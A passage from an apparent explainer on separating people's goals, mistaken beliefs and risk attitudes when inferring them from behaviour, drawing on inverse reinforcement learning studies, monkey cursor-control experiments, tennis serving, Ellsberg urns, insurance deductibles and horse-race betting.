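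Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real dynamics are too hard to plan with. The learned model would then describe how a player plans but not what they believe. Explaining the physics to this player would not help much, but the assistance might.

The study also provides little information about individual differences. The program assisted each participant using a model learned from earlier participants. The researchers later fitted a model to each participant's own unassisted play and found that it matched the one learned from earlier participants. Everyone may have made the same mistake, but the researchers could not have found much else by searching over game speed.

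These players were too bold, so the study is evidence that a false belief can make people reckless. Nobody has yet used it to test players who are too careful. In the example above, a player who thinks gravity adds 2 metres per second every second will start braking 50 metres up and stop about 14 metres above the ground. An observer who trusts the assumed reward would correctly infer that this player overestimates gravity.

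But the assumed reward is harder to trust for a careful player. People who keep crashing almost certainly don't want to crash, so a mistake is a natural explanation. A player who brakes early may know the physics perfectly and hate crashing more than the assumed reward implies. Researchers could test the method on careful players by letting people practise on a fast version of the game and then switching them to a slower one without telling them. They would know where any excessive caution came from, and could check whether the algorithm learned a model close to the fast version.

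### What happens to a risk-averse player

Besides a known reward, inverse soft Q-learning assumes that the person acts nearly optimally under the dynamics they believe in, that their beliefs stay the same while the observer watches, and that they are risk-neutral.

Reddy and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume fixed beliefs for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control. The survey gives this some support, since participants rated "I improved over time" at an average of only 3.08 for unassisted play, although they rated it 5.83 with assistance. Beliefs that change with practice would need a different model.

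An observer who assumes risk neutrality will misjudge the beliefs of walker B, who knows the odds but considers only the worst third of cases, and so takes the detour as often as C. If the observer fixes the penalty for a fall at 100, they will conclude that B thinks 3% of ledge walks end in a fall. The error grows with the walker's risk aversion. If B considered only the worst 2% of cases, the observer would conclude that B thinks half of all ledge walks end in a fall.

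The method would also infer 3% for walker A, so it attributes C's belief to all three walkers, just as standard IRL attributes A's reward to all three.

The same thing can happen in a long task. For each action, the observer can treat the worst distribution in a risk-averse person's envelope as that person's belief. The expected value under this distribution equals the value the risk-averse person used, so the values and the policy do not change. Therefore, for a single task with a known reward, the behaviour of anyone who applies a coherent risk measure one step at a time can also be explained by a false belief that puts extra probability on whatever would hurt them most.

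Using several tasks can expose the substitution if the tasks differ in which outcomes are worst, as the bonus made them differ in the driving example. But crashing in Lunar Lander is bad wherever the flags are, so the nine landing sites help little with a player who fears crashing. The game's physics also involve no chance, so a player who is certain what each button does faces no risk. Risk attitude can affect a player's choices only if the player is unsure about the physics.

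### Monkeys steering a cursor

Inferring beliefs from actions when the goal is known is an older idea than inverse soft Q-learning. Reddy and colleagues mention work by Rafferty and colleagues that inferred students' misconceptions from how they played educational games and used the results to give each student personalized hints. That method chose among a fixed list of possible misconceptions.

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into movements of a device. They found that a subject's internal model of the device differed from its real behaviour and explained the recorded neural signals better than the real behaviour did.

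*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied this in detail with two rhesus monkeys. Electrodes recorded from about 26 units (single nerve cells or small groups of cells) in one monkey's motor cortex and about 39 in the other's. A formula converted this activity into the velocity of a cursor on a screen. The monkeys got water for moving the cursor to one of 16 targets and holding it there. Their success rates were near 100% and their movements took less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

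The real dynamics are unusually clear in this set-up because the researchers chose the formula themselves. They also made the strong assumption that at every moment the monkey was trying to move the cursor straight towards the target. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's brain activity and 133 to affect the other's, so each monkey had to estimate the cursor's current position from what it had last seen and the commands it had sent since. Golub and colleagues searched for the formula under which the commands would point from this estimated position to the target.

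They then tested the fitted formula on movements they had not used for fitting. The errors in the commands' direction were about 65% smaller under this formula than under the real one. When the cursor wandered, the monkey's brain activity would often have sent it straight to the target if the cursor had followed the fitted formula. The researchers interpret this to mean that the monkeys were engaged in the task but wrong about how the cursor responded.

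To test whether random noise in the nerve cells could explain the result instead, Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic noise. The simulated activity matched the real formula better than the fitted one, the opposite of what they had found in the real monkeys. The fitted model also gave sensible results for speed, although they had assumed nothing about speed. According to the model, the monkeys meant to hold the cursor steadier before each movement and then move it faster than they managed to.

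The method failed when Golub and colleagues replaced the brain activity with the cursor's movements. The fitted models then left errors about as large as before, or larger. Many patterns of brain activity moved the cursor the same way but would have moved it differently under the monkey's internal model, and the cursor's path does not show which pattern occurred. Brain activity is the command here, as button presses are in Lunar Lander. To infer a person's beliefs, an observer needs to see the commands the person gives, because the resulting movements may not be enough.

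For one of the monkeys, the researchers also changed the formula partway through, and the fitted internal model gradually moved towards the new formula. It was therefore reasonable to assume that the monkey's beliefs were fixed only until the formula changed.

### What tennis servers believe

Economists have used the same strategy to study professional tennis players. Rust and three co-authors estimated servers' beliefs about their own chances, and Rawat and Rust cite this as an example of how a known reward helps to identify beliefs. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

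*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) used records of serves to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances can depend on the score and on the directions of recent serves. An unrestricted model of the serves and their outcomes would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. The researchers used a simpler form with 32 parameters for the outcomes, and Rawat and Rust note that this restriction is also necessary for identifying the beliefs.

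Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances from what happened after each serve, then calculated the best strategy for those chances. This strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's probability of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. These figures assume the receiver does not notice the new strategy and adapt to it.

Next, they estimated the beliefs under which the players' actual serves would be nearly optimal. Here they had to decide how far ahead a server plans. In one version, the server tries to win the whole game. In another, they try to win only the current point, and in a third, only the current serve. This choice had a large effect on the beliefs. The table compares how often four servers really won with how often they would expect to win according to two of the versions:

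| Server and receiver | Games the server won | Expected, if planning for the whole game | Expected, if planning for the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal serving to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% |
| Murray serving to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Agassi serving to Sampras | 87% | 72% | 85% |
| Djokovic serving to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 85% |

An observer who assumed that servers plan for the whole game would conclude that most of them are deeply pessimistic about their own serves. Small advantages on single points add up over a game, so a far-sighted server should exploit them. To explain why real servers do not, the observer has to assume they believe that all three directions offer almost the same chance of winning. In the best fit, servers also believe that faults are more common and won rallies rarer than they are.

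The statistical tests mostly reject this version. For the ten pairs that Anderson and colleagues examined most closely, their preferred model had servers planning for the whole game in one pair, the current point in four and the current serve in three. For the other two, they preferred a model that did not assume optimal play. The apparent pessimism therefore came largely from assuming too much foresight. An observer could make the same mistake with any careful person by assuming they plan further ahead than they do.

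Anderson and colleagues still conclude that most of the poor serving comes from false beliefs about the server's and the opponent's strengths and weaknesses. If Nadal used the real chances but planned only for the current point, he would win about 92% of his service games against Djokovic, the same as with full planning. His short horizon therefore explains almost none of the loss.

However, their fitting procedure uses one set of probabilities to explain both the server's choices and the real results of the serves, so the results pull the estimated beliefs towards the truth. A server's actual beliefs could be further from the truth than the estimates are.

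A reviewer of the study also objected that servers may know things the researchers do not, such as how tired or healthy they are that day. Anderson and colleagues reply that a strategy that ignores this private information would still win more often on average than the players' own. This is a good reason to think the players could do better, but a weaker reason to think they hold false beliefs, because a choice that seems to come from a false belief may sometimes come from knowing about a sore shoulder.

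Tennis avoids the problem with walker B, provided the server treats a service game as a single gamble. The game has only two results, and, as Cheng and colleagues noted, risk attitude makes no difference to choices with only two possible results. The hillside has three: a safe walk along the ledge, a detour and a fall.

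## Estimating goals and beliefs together

In tennis and Lunar Lander, an observer can make a good guess at the reward. More often, the observer doesn't know exactly how much a person minds a bad outcome or how likely the person thinks it is. Several methods are designed to infer both from the same behaviour.

Methods that estimate both will have trouble with cases like the hillside. If a walker is risk-neutral and detours on 73% of walks, an observer can infer only that the walker's believed chance of a fall, multiplied by the penalty the walker assigns to a fall, is 3. Walker A's 1% and 300 fit, and so do walker C's 3% and 100. Every other pair with the same product fits too, so the observer needs something besides the walks to choose among them.

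### Three unknowns in one likelihood

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues proposed one of the first general methods for estimating an agent's reward and beliefs together. The method also estimates the real dynamics. They developed it because most IRL methods require the dynamics as input, but an expert's demonstrations contain few examples of what happens when somebody acts badly, and there may be no simulator to provide them.

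Their method looks for the parameters that maximise

Σ log π(a | s) + Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

where both sums run over the observed steps. The action term, with π, depends on the reward and on the believed dynamics q. The outcome term depends only on the real dynamics p.

The program starts with random reward weights and a rough estimate of the dynamics from counts. It computes the soft-optimal policy, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to increase the total. A change in one belief also affects the values of earlier states, so the program passes the effect back through the states repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Herman and colleagues prove that this calculation always converges to a single answer.

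The formula does not connect q with p. If a walker took the ledge 10,000 times and fell 100 times, the outcome term would put the real chance of a fall at about 1%, but the action term would still depend only on the product of the believed chance and the cost.

Herman and colleagues made this connection in their experiments by assuming that the expert knew the dynamics completely, so that q = p and both terms were evidence about the same probabilities. This assumption is useful when important outcomes are rare. A walker who takes the ledge 27 times in 100 walks has a 76% chance of never falling, so the observer learns little from counting falls. If the observer knew that this walker counts a fall as 300, they could infer the 1% chance of falling from the ledge from how often the walker takes the detour.

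The test used a simulated agent that crossed a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, a move worked 80% of the time and otherwise took the agent to one side. In forest, a move worked only 30% of the time, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The reward had two weights, one for image brightness and one for reaching the goal, while the dynamics had 45 parameters. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from counts alone, and it estimated the dynamics more accurately. It also did better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second image.

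An agent that overestimated the difficulty of the forest would also have gone the long way round. The experiments included no such agent. A method that assumes the expert's beliefs match the real dynamics (q = p) could only have explained that agent's route by inferring that the forest was more difficult than it is or that the reward was different. Herman and colleagues leave the difference between the expert's beliefs and the real dynamics to future work.

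### How reward and belief compete

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) shows how an algorithm behaves when it can adjust both the demonstrator's estimated reward and their estimated beliefs about the environment. Under soft-optimal choice, an observed action becomes more probable when its value rises relative to the alternatives. The algorithm can raise that value by increasing the reward for what follows the action, or by shifting the believed probabilities towards next states with a high value V(s′). Without some restraint, it does both, and also makes the believed outcomes of other actions worse, so it cannot tell a large reward from false optimism.

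For a careful demonstrator, the algorithm instead has to lower the value of the ledge, which it can do by raising either the penalty for a fall or the demonstrator's believed chance of falling.

With no further guidance, even the choice of units can decide between them. Suppose a program starts from the observer's first guess, 1% and 100, and increases the likelihood in small steps, always in the steepest direction. If it stores the chance as a fraction and the cost in single units, it stops at almost exactly 3% and 100, which describes walker C. If it stores the chance as a percentage and the cost in tens of thousands, it stops at almost exactly 1% and 300, which describes walker A. With percentages and hundreds, it stops at 1.73% and 173. All three answers fit the walks perfectly. They differ because a step of a given size changes a quantity stored as 0.01 by a much larger proportion than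 one stored as 100, so the program mostly adjusts whichever quantity has the smaller number.

Wei and colleagues restrain the beliefs with a prior. Their method maximises the average, over the observed steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log q(s′ | s, a)

The added term is larger when the believed dynamics q assign a high probability to what actually happened next, and λ expresses how accurate the observer expects the expert's beliefs to be. With λ = 1, the objective is the one Herman and colleagues used in their experiments, where q and p were equal. Wei and colleagues liken the earlier method to using a very small λ, a comparison that fits the method's general form better than the version Herman and colleagues tested.

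A prior usually loses influence as data accumulate, but this one keeps its full weight because it contains a term for every observed step.

### How the prior turns walker C into walker A

Suppose the observer has a very long record of walker C, including many walks along the ledge. C's choices have the same probability under every pair with a product of 3. The accuracy term is highest when the believed chance matches the real frequency of falls, 1%. The best estimate is therefore 1% and 300, so the method gives C the same description as walker A.

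Even a weak prior is enough. If the cost can take any value, the two terms never conflict, so any λ above zero gives the same answer. The strength of the prior matters only if something also constrains the cost.

For example, an observer might start with guesses of 1% for the believed chance and 100 for the cost, and express the uncertainty about each as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The walks require the product to be three times as large as these guesses imply. The most probable explanation divides this increase according to how unsure the observer was about each quantity:

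| The observer's view at the start | Inferred belief about the chance of a fall | Inferred cost of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the walker knows the real chance | 1% | 300 |
| Three times as unsure of the cost as of the belief | 1.12% | 269 |
| Equally unsure of both | 1.73% | 173 |
| Three times as unsure of the belief as of the cost | 2.69% | 112 |
| Certain that a fall costs the walker 100 | 3% | 100 |

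Every row predicts detours on 73% of walks, so observing more walks would not change the division. An observer may have good reasons for choosing one of these starting points, such as knowing that the walker is new to the hill, but the conclusion about what the walker values then depends on those reasons.

Careful people also pose a problem for an accuracy prior that relies on their own demonstrations. Someone who always takes the detour provides no outcomes on the ledge, so the accuracy term doesn't limit what they may believe about it. A short record can also mislead. If the observer sees 27 ledge walks and no falls, the accuracy term is highest when the believed chance of a fall is zero. To keep the product of that chance and the penalty for a fall at 3, the method pushes the chance towards zero and the penalty towards infinity. The observer can avoid this by limiting the reward's magnitude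 or by adding records of other people on the ledge.

### Testing the accuracy prior

Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a five-by-five grid. A simulated expert travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right, and each method received 100 journeys of 50 steps. The methods divided a total weight of 1 among the cells, giving more to those the expert seemed to be aiming for. For comparison, a two-stage method estimated the dynamics from outcomes and then kept them fixed while inferring the reward.

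| Method | Weight on the true goal | Weight on the goal and the two cells next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

The inferred beliefs show why the weak prior did badly. When the researchers simulated journeys under the dynamics inferred with λ = 0.001, the agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. The algorithm had wrongly attributed part of the expert's progress to dynamics that made the goal easier to reach. The two-stage method also produced impossible moves, but in more random directions.

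On the hillside, any positive λ was enough because the cost was unrestricted and the calculation was exact. In the grid, the reward depended only on the cell, and a very weak prior did not constrain the beliefs enough.

A larger test used three simulated robots that run, hop or walk. For each robot, every method received ten expert demonstrations and one of three sets of other movement records, giving nine settings. The two algorithms by Wei and colleagues did better than earlier methods in six settings, almost equalled the best in two, and did clearly worse in one, where the other records covered little of what the expert did.

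Part of this success comes from the joint method's pessimism where it has no data. With a large λ, the method keeps its estimate of the dynamics accurate where it has observed outcomes and assumes close to the worst elsewhere. The resulting policy therefore avoids places the data do not cover, whatever the expert's reason for not going there. This avoidance is useful for a robot that must not fall over, but it is not evidence about the expert's values.

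The scores in the robot test measure how well the learned policy performs. Neither test included an expert with a known false belief, and an accuracy prior will look good when the expert knows the dynamics. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

Their method also uses a single dynamics model for both the expert's beliefs and the learner's planning. If it did discover that C believes the chance of falling is 3%, a machine using it would plan with the same mistaken figure. Herman and colleagues' general formula separates the expert's beliefs from the learner's planning model, so a machine could use C's beliefs to infer C's values and then plan with the real chance.

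### Foraging with a mistaken model

*Inverse rational control*, a related approach developed by neuroscientists, assumes that an animal acts sensibly given its own, possibly wrong, model of a task. It estimates that model and the animal's rewards and costs together.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the approach on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random. The animal cannot see inside, but a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint. It can press a button to open a box, travel between the boxes or rest in the middle. Unlike the walkers, it has to keep revising its estimate of the current situation as the colours change. How it does so depends on its fixed assumptions about the boxes, and the researchers made these wrong on purpose:

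| Chance in each time step | Real | Assumed by the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 15% | 20% |
| Food appears in box 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 4% | 8% |

The animal also overestimated how informative the colours were. It valued a piece of food at 1, pressing the button at −0.3, each step of travel at −0.2 and a moment's rest in the middle at 0.2.

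The observer sees the colours, the actions and the food obtained, but not the animal's estimates, so the algorithm alternates between two calculations. Given a guess at the animal's assumptions and costs, it works out what the animal probably thought about each box at each moment. It then adjusts that guess to make the observed record more probable. Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

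After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values, and the remaining errors offset one another. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original animal did, which would have led it to press the button more, but it also had a larger penalty for pressing. When Wu and colleagues ran a new simulation with the fitted values, the fitted animal chose each action about as often as the original did and waited about as long between presses.

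Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited amount of data and expect them to shrink with more. That is reasonable here, because their model is far more constrained than the general case. A single button cost has to fit presses at many levels of confidence, after different colours and waits, whereas the walker on the hillside faces the same choice every time. The result also depends on the model having the right form, which was guaranteed here because the same model generated the data. An animal that found its second press in a row more tiring than its first would violate the assumption of a single cost.

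*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks with continuous movement. The method trains agents to act optimally across a range of possible assumptions and penalties, then searches this range for the combination that best explains the observed behaviour. It recovered both the reward and the assumed dynamics of a simulated agent. Wei and colleagues point out that the training requires a known range of tasks, which limits where the method applies.

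Researchers have since used inverse rational control on real subjects, including autistic people who steered with a joystick towards briefly visible targets. When it was applied to a monkey on a steering task, the fitted model suggested that the animal valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. A monkey that expected to steer badly when turning might choose the same targets, so this conclusion depends on how well the model captures the monkey's beliefs about its own steering. Researchers can't check the inferred values against the true ones, as they can with a simulated animal.

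### Learning the beliefs first

An observer can avoid some of the ambiguity between goals and beliefs by learning the beliefs separately. Reddy and colleagues first infer beliefs from tasks with known rewards, using inverse soft Q-learning, then keep those beliefs fixed while they infer the reward of a new task.

Suppose a player presses "left". The player may want to go left, or may want to go down and think that this button moves them down. If the observer knows the target is below the player, the press is evidence about what the player thinks the button does. Once the observer has learned what the player thinks it does, a press of the same button in a new task is evidence about where the player wants to go.

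Reddy and colleagues compared three options on their grid of 49 cells, using the simulated user who made the same mistakes about the buttons in every cell. The score was the true reward collected by a policy trained on the inferred reward function:

| What the observer does about beliefs | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the user knows the real dynamics | Failed to learn the user's reward |
| Estimates beliefs and reward together | Better than chance, but much worse than learning beliefs first |
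| Learns beliefs first, on tasks with known rewards | Learned an accurate reward |

To estimate goals and beliefs together, they used a variant of Herman and colleagues' method that lets the beliefs differ from the real dynamics. They note that their own algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that learning the correct beliefs is then usually too difficult.

The comparison shows how much extra information helps more than it shows which algorithm is better, because only the observer who learned the beliefs first had demonstrations with known rewards. Learning the beliefs first also requires that they carry over from one task to the next, as they did for this user. For a careful walker, a suitable first task would be hard to find. It would have to involve the same ledge and a loss that the observer already knows, and few people can quantify how much they would mind a fall.

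### Risk attitude is still missing

All the methods so far assume that the demonstrator takes plain averages, so an observer using them would mistake the risk-averse walker B for one of the other two. An observer with an accuracy prior would describe B as walker A, and one who learned the beliefs first would describe B as walker C.

Singh and colleagues' driving model estimates cost weights together with a risk envelope, but the envelope does not separate risk aversion from false beliefs.

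*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a more general framework, in which an investigator chooses which features of a decision-maker to fix and which to infer. In the main example, the investigator fixes the reward and infers how consistently the person picks the best action, how optimistic or pessimistic they are about the dynamics, and how readily they change their mind.

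Their measure of optimism applies to a person who is unsure which probabilities are correct. Let K be the average future value under one candidate set of probabilities. The person values an action's future at

b log E[exp(K/b)]

where E averages over the candidates. A negative b describes a pessimist, a positive b an optimist, and a b far from zero somebody close to neutral. For example, suppose a walker thinks there is a 25% chance that the ledge is dangerous, with falls on 4% of walks, and that otherwise it is completely safe. With a fall cost of 100, K is −4 or 0, and the plain average is −1. With b = −1, the ledge is worth about −2.67, so the walker prefers the detour.

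We can interpret this formula as a belief that leans towards the dangerous case, but it is also the certainty equivalent of a person with exponential utility who dislikes uncertainty about the odds. The parameter b therefore measures a kind of caution, but we can't tell from b alone whether that caution comes from belief or attitude.

Jarrett and colleagues also give an example of how ordinary IRL merges different biases. A simulated doctor can order tests that are right 70% of the time, or stop and make a diagnosis. Each test lowers the reward by 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36, a ratio of −3.6. One doctor overreacts to test results. Another interprets them correctly but needs too little evidence before deciding. Both diagnose the disease after two positive tests in a row, while an unbiased doctor would wait for a third. Ordinary IRL estimated their ratios at −2.70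 and −2.60, underestimating how much both doctors mind mistakes. When given the true reward, Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished the two biases.

Nobody can specify the true reward for real doctors with the same confidence. Jarrett and colleagues applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, using a reward they chose themselves. They estimated b at 3.86 for patients overall, but at about 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpret this as much less optimism about the higher-risk groups. But they used the same reward for every group. If doctors think a late diagnosis does more harm to some patients than to others, the estimates could reflect this difference in values rather than a difference in optimism.

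## Choices and measurements that separate the three

An observer cannot tell the three walkers apart by watching the same walk every day, even if they estimate the walker's goals and beliefs together. Changing the choice, for example by telling the walker the odds, can make the three respond differently.

### Three changes to the walker's choice

The table shows the penalty each walker gives the alternative to the detour. The detour's penalty is still 2. The last column shows the person from an earlier section who knows the odds, gives a fall a penalty of 100, and dislikes the ledge itself, which adds a separate penalty of 2.

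| What the observer does | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Dislikes ledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Announces that the chance of a fall is 1% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Replaces the ledge with a certain injury, one hundredth as bad as a fall | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Announces that the chance of a fall is 50% | 150 | 100 | 50 | 52 |

The first announcement changes only C's choices, because the others already knew the figure. If C believes it, C takes the detour on 27% of walks instead of 73%. With σ = 1, each detour after the announcement makes A or B more likely relative to C by a factor of about 2.7, and each ledge walk makes them less likely by the same factor. Ten walks after the announcement typically shift the odds by a factor of about 100, whereas even 10,000 walks without it don't shift them.

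The injury is certain, so neither beliefs nor risk attitude can affect the choice. Walker A counts a fall as 300 and the injury as 3, and takes the detour. B and C count the injury as 1 and accept it. The first two tests together separate A, B and C.

They do not separate B from the person who dislikes ledges, which is why the third test is useful. At 50%, the loss A assigns to the ledge rises to 150, but B's stops at 100, the loss from a single fall. C's is 50, and the person who dislikes ledges adds only 2 to that. All four would avoid such a ledge if the alternative were a certain loss of 2, so the observer has to offer larger certain losses. At a certain loss of 75, A and B still avoid the ledge and the other two take it. At 120, only A avoids it.

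The first test fails if C does not fully believe the sign. If C gives the sign and their own estimate equal weight, their new estimate is 2% and they take each path half the time. If C ignores the sign, they keep taking the detour but accept the injury, so the observer mistakes them for B.

The second test requires an injury that the walker considers one hundredth as bad as a fall, but that ratio depends on the walker's values. If A shares the observer's view of small injuries and differs only about serious ones, A counts the injury as 1 and also looks like B. A standard gamble could measure the ratio, but the walker's risk attitude would affect the answer.

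The third test would require lying about the risk on a ledge where the real chance of a fall is 1%, and nobody should build a ledge where it is 50%. The observer could instead use a 50% chance of a small loss. This works for B because CVaR scales in proportion to the size of the loss, but it does not work for people whose utility is nearly linear for small amounts and curved for large ones.

### Changing which outcome is bad

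Suppose C assumes that every sign understates the danger threefold. If a sign gives a 1% chance of a fall, C acts as if the chance were 3%. B also multiplies the weight of a fall by three, so the two make the same choices for every announced chance up to one third. As long as a fall is the bad outcome, we cannot tell them apart by changing the announced chance within that range.

The observer can separate them by making a fall the *good* outcome, as the bonus for braking would in the driving game. For example, the observer could pick one of last year's ledge walks at random from a logbook and sell two tickets. One pays 100 euros if that walk ended in a fall, and the other pays 100 euros if it did not. If each walker treats these bets as they treat the ledge, and values money in proportion to the amount, they would pay at most:

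| Ticket pays 100 euros if the walk | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ended in a fall | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| did not end in a fall | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Total for both | 100 | 97 | 100 |

C uses the same 3% for both tickets, so C's prices add up to 100 euros. B's envelope contains every chance of a fall from 0 to 3%, and B uses whichever end is worse for the ticket on offer. B's prices therefore add up to less than 100 euros, which no single belief can explain. The observer has to sell the tickets separately, because somebody who owned both would be sure of 100 euros. The logbook is also limited, because C may believe that other people fall on 1% of walks but that C would fall on 3%.

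Real people seem to fail the adding-up test even when they know the odds. In *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) asked 800 people to value gambles with stated probabilities. On average, participants found a 10% chance of winning 30 as good as a sure 6.33, more than twice the average payout of 3, and a 90% chance as good as a sure 20.77, well below the average payout of 27. These values sum to 27.10, although the two chances together guarantee 30. Careless answers would pull both values towards the middle, but would not obviously lower their sum this way.

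These participants sought risk at 10% and avoided it at 90%, so a single number like B's α would not describe them. If people treat falls in a similar way, an observer who measures their attitude at an announced 50% cannot assume the same attitude holds at 1%.

Daniel Ellsberg's urns are the classic example of choices that no single belief about the odds can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is that colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they have to bet on red or on black. For a fixed belief to explain this, they would have to think that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the second urn, which is impossible. A stronger desire for $100 cannot explain it either, because the prize is the same for both urns.

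A set of beliefs explains it easily. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and who plans for the worst, assumes 40% red when betting on red and 60% red when betting on black, so they give either bet a 40% chance of winning. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, stressed that such choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule, even though they do not maximise average utility under any probabilities.

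EconPort, a website with software for economics experiments, describes a version with a single urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a person with a fixed belief about the mix prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, they must think there are fewer than 30 black balls. If yellow then also wins in both bets, the same belief still favours red, because yellow adds equally to both. But a person who plans for the worst switches to the bet on black or yellow, because those balls certainly total 60, while red and yellow could total as few as 30.

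The urns test for aversion to unknown odds, which may differ from aversion to known odds. Walker B, who knows the chance of a fall, might have no preference between the urns. A person may also avoid the second urn because they suspect that the organiser filled it to make their colour lose. The organiser can address this suspicion by sealing the urn before the person names a colour.

### Insurance against one loss and against two

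Insurance buyers make choices like the walkers' with real money. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance. Each household chose a *deductible*, the part of a loss that it pays itself, and a lower deductible cost more. The researchers predicted each household's chance of a claim from company records and found that households acted as though a 2% chance were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%.

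They could separate these inflated weights from ordinary utility curvature because households chose among more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay at most $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. One explanation is that it values every dollar equally but treats the chance as 10%, in which case it would pay up to $25 to go from $500 to $250. Another is that it uses the correct 5% but has an exponential utility curved enough to explain the $50. It would then pay only about $18 for the same reduction from $500 to $250, because a curved utility gives the most extra importance to the largest losses.

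However, they could not tell whether households believed the chance was 8%, as C would, or knew it was 2% and gave it extra weight. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) showed why in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*. They compared a false belief with *rank-dependent probability weighting*, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks against the others, as in Buchak's theory. When there is one possible loss and it is always the worst outcome, each model gives it a single weight, and any weight that fits one model also fits the other.

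The models differ when there are two possible losses. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their probabilities, with the first loss larger, and suppose the buyer ignores the chance of both happening. A mistaken buyer gives each loss a weight ψ(μ) that depends only on its own probability. A rank-dependent buyer gives the larger loss the weight π(μ₁) and the smaller one the rest of their joint weight, π(μ₁ + μ₂) − π(μ₁). If the buyer changes the deductibles so that the second loss becomes the larger, the rank-dependent weights change.

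Barseghyan et al. used the same curve for π and ψ in their simulation, based on their earlier estimates. If each loss has a 9.1% chance, the mistaken buyer gives each a weight of 14.7%. The rank-dependent buyer gives 14.7% to the loss with the higher deductible and 4.2% to the other, which encourages equal deductibles. If both deductibles start at $500, this buyer weights the extra exposure from raising one at 14.7%, but the extra protection from lowering one at only 4.2%.

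The simulation had 5,000 buyers of each kind, and each buyer chose two deductibles, each from $100, $250, $500 and $1,000. The correlation between a buyer's two deductibles was 0.05 under misperception and 0.70 under rank-dependent weighting. When the misperception model was fitted to the rank-dependent buyers' choices, with beliefs, utility curvature and noise all free to vary, even the best fit produced a correlation of only 0.03. Because the buyers were simulated, the result shows that the test can work but not which model describes real people.

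The test would also miss walker B. Barseghyan and colleagues mention an exception in which each loss's weight is a fixed multiple of its probability, and CVaR has this form for rare losses. If B faces a 1% chance of a fall and a 1% chance of a rockfall, each gets a weight of 3%, regardless of which is worse. The weights depend on which is worse only when the two chances add up to more than one third.

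Some real buyers might also choose equal deductibles for simplicity. Others might think about each policy separately, so that each choice is again the case with one loss. In their survey *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) call for more attention to this kind of "mental accounting", the way people turn a complicated situation into particular gambles.

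### Bets on horses

Horse-race betting raises the same question for people who take too much risk. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bettors who always backed the favourite lost 5.5% of their money on average, while those who backed horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%. Bettors may accept the larger losses because they enjoy risk, or because they overestimate small chances of winning. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) describes a shift in the literature from the first explanation to the second.

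Snowberg and Wolfers show that bets on a single winner cannot reveal whether risk preferences or mistaken beliefs explain the odds, because either a utility curve or a set of mistaken beliefs can be chosen to fit them exactly. They cite two earlier attempts that used such bets and reached opposite conclusions. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore fitted each model to the win bets and used it to predict the prices of combined bets, such as the *exacta*, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order.

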